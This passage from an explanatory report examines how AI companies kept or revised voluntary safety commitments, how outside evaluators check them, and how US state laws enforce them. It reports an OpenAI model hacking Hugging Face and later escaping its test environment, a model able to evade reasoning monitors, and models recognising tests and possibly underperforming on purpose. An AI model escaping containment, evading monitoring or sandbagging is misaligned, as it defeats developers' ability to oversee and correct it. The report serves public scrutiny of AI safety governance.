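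The two remaining duties to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. Anthropic also needs clear evidence about its rivals, and it concedes in its policy that it will often not have enough information. The race model predicts the most corner-cutting in the first row's situation, where Anthropic has no duty to delay.

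The old duty had exceptions too. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. In an analysis published with the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund therefore see the main change as the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will add to them if rivals are careful or far behind.

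Some future safeguards, most importantly the protection of model weights against theft by states, also became recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic also raised one threshold. Previously, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

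Anthropic did not lower the safeguards already in use, and it promised to keep the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It added regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. The reports explain why the company decided to go ahead with a model, and they also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

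- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
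- **Safeguards out of reach.** Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

The policy also says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it was withdrawing the promise in anticipation of the problem. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it referred to "heightened competition".

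Many critics were unpersuaded. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes a widespread view among outsiders that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that such commitments by any AI company are now worth very little. He asks why anyone else should make this promise if Anthropic couldn't keep it. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, which a report admitting high risk would not be.

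Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new version more favourably, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Such a promise would have cost little compared with a pause, and it would have given outsiders a minimum spending commitment, which no major voluntary text contains. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the change log of version 3.4.

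### Late and missing system cards

Publishing a system card is much less of a burden than pausing, but a company that has to publish one on launch day must first finish its tests and write them up. In 2025, with new models arriving every few weeks, several companies released models before publishing their system cards.

| Product | Public release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
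| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025; fuller version 28 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest conflict with the 2023 White House commitments, under which the company had promised a report with every significant new public release. Google introduced the model as its most intelligent, so the scope clause gave it little excuse for releasing the model without a report. In early April, it told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the model card would come when the model was generally available. Yet anyone with a free account could use the model within a week of launch. The first card was six pages long and did not mention Google's own Frontier Safety Framework. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking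 its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. That is easier to defend, since the White House commitments cover only models more powerful than earlier ones, and OpenAI already had models that were stronger in some respects. xAI never signed those commitments, so its delay in publishing Grok 4's safety results did not break them, although the public went without the results for six weeks.

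None of these companies renounced the promise to publish. They interpreted words such as "significant" and "release" in ways that suited their launch schedules.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face during testing, which surprised OpenAI's officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). A few weeks later, the company had to apply the most demanding part of its safety framework for the first time.

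OpenAI had already softened that part once. Under the first version, from December 2023, it would continue to develop a model only if the remaining risk was "high" or lower. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, sums up the old "critical" level as "do not train further". In April 2025, OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* replaced this with a conditional rule. A model that reached the critical threshold needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk even during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a separate clause that allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

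The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI itself decides what "sufficiently" means. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

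The pause and release took less than two months:

- **After the breach.** OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted the work job by job.
- **7 August.** The company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the breach. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out, it paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.
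- **18 August.** OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error with rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **28 August.** It restarted that run.
- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
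- **3 September.** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The system card came out the same day.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI paused any development for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had reached the threshold, and none of its August statements used the clause about rivals.

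But the pause was limited. Smaller-scale training continued, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be critical. OpenAI wrote the security standard, tested the model against it and decided that it had passed. Some of its published evidence supports that decision. In a test based on the July incident, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and could evade monitoring when testers told it to try. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on for the release. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this result on launch day.

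#### What the rewrite changed

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI changed its practices before it revised the framework's text. Six weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

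In practice, the main change is that the strictest checks now start earlier. The 2025 framework mostly covered what OpenAI had to do before releasing a model, and even at the critical level it largely left safeguards during development undefined. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest.

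OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company also isolates risky work more strictly from the internet and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

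In September it went further and argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

#### The earlier warnings

OpenAI could have made some of these changes before the breach. The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (the story's opening appears in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time (reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned,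 months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response to their warning.

The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the warning was given, but the claim that nothing followed comes from the employees. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, but also that it needed to improve faster. OpenAI's technical report on the breach partly supports the employees' account. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the report shows the company had missed several signs, weeks before the attack, that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

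Despite the August measures, a model got out of its test environment and onto the internet, and OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most capable models on 20 September, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) adds that OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

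### Why some promises held

Named thresholds seem to have helped. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 each applied a written rule for a particular level of ability while still unsure whether the model had reached that level. OpenAI's compute promise had a number but no date for any part of it, so there was no day when OpenAI clearly broke it. System cards have an obvious due date, the day of release, but Google could avoid it by calling the release an experiment.

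OpenAI stopped some work right after the breach, before it had any worrying results for Astra, so a threshold alone does not explain the pause. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. The order of events suggests that the breach had a large effect. Two employees had asked for better monitoring months earlier, when it would have slowed a launch, and by their account got nothing, but after the breach OpenAI accepted much greater delays.

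How long each company expected a stop to last explains its decision better than its rivals' conduct does. OpenAI could fix its test environments and resume within weeks. Anthropic might have had to stop for a safeguard that RAND considered impossible for a company to build alone, with no idea when it could start again. Rivals' conduct explains less than the companies' statements suggest. OpenAI paused although its competitors had not agreed to do the same, and Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down, as Constantin reported. Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise six months earlier, before any rival's conduct had tested it.

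OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. In a proposal for shared safety rules, it argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Both frameworks had revision clauses, yet one company paused while the other removed the duty to pause, so these clauses did not determine whether a promise lasted. They did affect how promises ended. Anthropic published its new text and its reasons, so critics could compare the two versions line by line. The compute promise had no procedure for changing it, and the public learned of the problem from people who had left the company or spoke anonymously.

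These few cases come from a handful of companies, and they became known because something went wrong or a company chose to publish. If a company quietly delayed a model to keep a promise, that would be much harder to find.

### When revising a promise is justified

Companies wrote their first frameworks before the dangers existed, so some of what they promised was bound to be wrong. Anthropic's early policy required a full round of tests every three months, but the company found that this led teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and it extended the interval to six months. It had also planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model reached a set level of ability to copy itself and act alone, but later decided that this level did not justify the stricter standard. Holding a company to a rule it now has good reason to think is mistaken would waste safety staff's time and could make its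 models less safe.

OpenAI's breach is an even better argument for revising safety frameworks. The danger came from a model that was still being tested, a stage that OpenAI's framework barely covered. A company that followed that framework exactly and never changed it would have had little reason to monitor the tests in which the breach began.

Promises that can never change also give companies bad incentives. If reaching a threshold means an indefinite halt, a company has a strong reason to decide that its model hasn't reached it. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's arguments for its new policy. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. The second would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger its models added. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the public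 is better off knowing that while governments still have time to act.

This defence is strongest when a company changes a promise because it has learned something new about the danger or the safeguards. Anthropic's finding that biological tests give ambiguous results qualifies, although uncertainty about a serious risk could also be a reason for more caution. The conduct of rivals and the mood in Washington make a promise harder to keep, but they do not show that the model is any safer. Anthropic replies that pausing alone might not make the world safer either, if careless developers then took the lead. That could be true, but it depends on a prediction about competitors that a company has an interest in making.

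Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish the new version and record the differences, but it may do so on the day the changes take effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

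## Can outsiders check what companies report?

Most of what the public knows about whether companies keep their promises comes from the companies' own documents, leaks or accidents. An *external evaluator*, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or examines its safety practices, could supply better evidence. Since the autumn of 2026, a few evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with much more access than outsiders had before. Both companies agreed to this voluntarily, and both have a say in how much of the evidence the public sees.

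### What evaluators can establish

| Kind of check | What the evaluator works with | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a company's risk report | The report, sometimes with unpublished sections and data | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Whether the company left out or misreported evidence |
| Test of a finished model | The model itself, usually shortly before release | That the model has an ability or flaw the testers found | That it has no others; how the company uses and monitors it internally |
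| Embedded assessment | Internal data, staff interviews and training records, for weeks or months | How the company trains, uses and monitors its models | Anything outside the agreed scope and access |

A document review requires the least access, but it can still uncover mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found that the staff survey behind this argument was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR had some unpublished material, and a reviewer with only the public report might not have noticed the miscounted answer.

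Testers who work with a finished model get much firmer evidence of danger than of safety. If they persuade it to explain how to make a dangerous virus, they have proved that it can, but if they fail, a more skilful tester might still succeed. The timing is also a problem, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened well before outsiders would usually test a model. Such a test also reveals little about whether the company monitors all its internal uses or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this argument, but the break-in is a good example of the timing problem.

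### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough published outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has safeguards for them.

From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw internal test scores, figures on training compute and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Lorica's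 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

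The main evidence it could publish is an index that combines many test scores into one number. In METR's preferred analysis, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analysis choices give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A sceptical reader of the public figures could therefore conclude that the acceleration is modest.

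METR had seen more than that, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help its rivals move faster. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't examine the reasoning behind one of METR's most important findings, that nothing obvious would stop the acceleration from continuing.

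Under its published approach to transparency, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material, and its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check METR's judgement, which matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

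#### The factor of two

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

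The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress from an earlier baseline. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but outsiders could not have learned from the public report how close the company was to its own threshold.

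#### A request from Parliament

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but considered the omitted material too sensitive to share. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic says rivals could use the information. That is a good reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a committee in confidence.

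### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. On 15 October it announced that it had begun with a team from METR. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members received company hardware, office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis.

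That is a real change from the older terms, which still applied to a METR review published five days later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers can't know how many critical reviews go unpublished under terms like these.

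Anthropic plans to use several evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others. It states that evaluators should have expertise in frontier models and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does.

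OpenAI's version is narrower. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and each has its own task:

- **Apollo Research** is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
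- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- **Transluce**, a research group, will spend six weeks on site assessing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. It describes the arrangement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
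- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

The publication terms are better than giving OpenAI a veto. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. The terms are stricter for what Apollo learns from interviews with employees. According to an Apollo statement reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly.

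This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would also apply when an employee contradicts the company. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that executives had dismissed a warning about monitoring, as two OpenAI employees say happened before the Hugging Face breach. Without a document to support the engineer's claim, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz approved of the evaluators chosen and was glad the pilot was happening at all, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise.

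### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK government's AI Security Institute do much of the testing before release. Companies give them access voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, with CAISI's predecessor. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that officials described these partnerships as based on Biden-era agreements that the Trump administration had renegotiated.

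Under the new agreements, companies regularly send CAISI unreleased models, which it tests for risks in hacking, biosecurity and autonomous action. Some versions may have weakened safeguards or none, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. With these versions, testers can measure what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards. When the safeguards are on, the result depends on both how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work.

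Leading developers endorsed government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Neither body can order a company to hold back a model, so a bad result delays a release only if the company decides to wait. Test results can still lead to changes in a product. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Flaws like these are easy to act on because the repair is quick and customers benefit. Outsiders don't know what a company would do if testers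 found a problem that took six months to fix.

The testers publish selectively. The two institutes released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI could test the DeepSeek models without the company's permission because anyone can download the weights. For most American models, the public gets at best a short passage in the company's system card. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that secrecy about the voluntary federal review framework could also leave companies that weren't at the White House briefing unsure whether to opt in.

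### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has noticed that it is being tested. METR researchers used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Often the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap, according to a November 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*. Recognising a test does not prove that a model changes its behaviour in response, but earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of tests and oversight does affect what they do.

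A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so good behaviour in an alignment test is weaker evidence than it looks. Bad behaviour is still informative. Capability tests have a related weakness, since a model could in principle perform badly on purpose and appear less dangerous than it is.

Embedded evaluators can reduce the problem of models recognising tests by reading records of the models' ordinary work. Apollo plans to look for attempts to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use, and METR will search the records of a real training run. These records are also imperfect evidence because some models, such as OpenAI's Astra, can evade monitoring.

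### How independent are the evaluators?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It therefore depends on the company for access, though not for income. A harsh critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

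METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that these ties make it lenient. In 2026 it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on one major risk was inadequate, and later that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it had not declared. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because companies choose their evaluators, and a company that disliked METR's findings could choose a different evaluator next time.

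Other evaluators have commercial ties. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude to large businesses. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic financially, but it has a reason to want Claude to keep a good reputation. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He noted that Goodfire had reportedly turned the offer down, but he thought its part of the pilot looked a lot like contract work.

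The 2026 White House accord requires an independent assessment but does not define who may carry it out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might even have its safety controls approved by the firm that designed them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord's terms clearly leave the gap she describes.

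Financial auditors work under much stricter rules, even though the companies they audit also pay them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires companies listed in the United States to have an independent board committee hire and oversee the auditor. The auditor may not own shares in its client, keep its books or design its financial systems, and the partner in charge must hand over to another after five years. A public oversight board inspects audit firms and can punish them. The auditor's opinion goes to shareholders as well as the board. Gyges argues that, by those standards, METR as an organisation would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

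Unlike accountants, AI evaluators also have very few standards to check against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. She points out that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to be proved false, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can still check whether a monitoring system is running and whether somebody reads its alerts. Deciding whether those controls are good enough takes expert judgement, which outsiders can examine only if they can see the evidence behind it.

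#### Staff and security

Experienced evaluators are scarce. METR's assessment of one question at one company took about six months of one person's work. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take about two years of one person's work. The accord calls for an assessment of all the main safety controls at six companies, and keeping a team of Apollo's size at each all year would take 36 people in total. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Large audit and consulting firms could supply many more staff, but, as Desai observes, experience with internal controls does not qualify someone to judge a model's behaviour, or vice versa.

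Wide access also makes an evaluator a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March 2026. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both cases as near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets would need security close to theirs, which is hard for a nonprofit to afford if it takes no payment from them.

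### Audits under the accord

As of early December 2026, none of the six signatories had announced a completed external audit under the accord. Anthropic linked its work with METR to the accord, and OpenAI presented its pilot as a way of meeting the accord's terms. METR's November report is not such an audit, because METR began that work before the accord existed and studied the speed of Anthropic's research, not whether the company's safety controls work.

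Stan reports that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors they hire this December to finish. The minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the company has written down what its controls are supposed to achieve. By the same date, the companies only "aim" to convene the board committee that reviews compliance. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will end in mid-March if they began when OpenAI announced the pilot.

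## What has binding law changed in the United States?

Two states have made some of AI companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each company decides how strict its framework is. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, and California's biggest case against an AI company relies mainly on much older law.

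### Who the state laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to make developers act safely.

California's SB 53, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, applies to two groups. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting its training into stages. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers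 have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large ones.

Almost everything in the act concerns *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a case in which a chatbot encourages one teenager to self-harm.

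New York's law began as a tougher bill, which allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, so she signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they bring the law into line with California's. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same definitions and compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's universities.

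### Old promises and new duties

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They made publication mandatory because not every developer reported enough. The table shows which duties have a voluntary precedent.

| Duty | Earlier voluntary version | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul commitments | Yes, and comply with it | Yes, in more detail, and comply with it |
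| Publish a report with each new frontier model | 2023 White House commitments | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Explain changes to the framework | Seoul commitments | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | None as specific | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
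| Report critical safety incidents to the state | None as specific | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of knowing or reasonably believing that one has occurred |
| Report an imminent danger to life | None | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | None | Yes | No |
| File a disclosure statement and help pay for oversight | None | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

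A company's framework must cover ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a developer could arguably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses any. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, so that explanation is less likely to be enough there.

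Neither law includes the strongest promise in the Seoul text, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't reduce enough. A state could enforce such a halt only if the company had written one into its own framework. The company may rewrite that framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was in force on 24 February 2026 but did not prevent Anthropic from replacing its general duty to pause with narrower ones that day. But the act would expose a company to a fine if it kept a pause rule on its website and ignored it.

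Neither law requires a company to disclose how much money, staff or compute it devotes to safety.

#### Whistleblowers and misleading statements

SB 53's protections for employees are among its most original parts. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

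SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 might have protected the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, depending on their jobs and on whether they had reason to think the danger was catastrophic. Protection from retaliation would not have required anyone to follow their advice. New York's final law has no such protection and dropped a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

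Both laws also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

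#### The size of the fines

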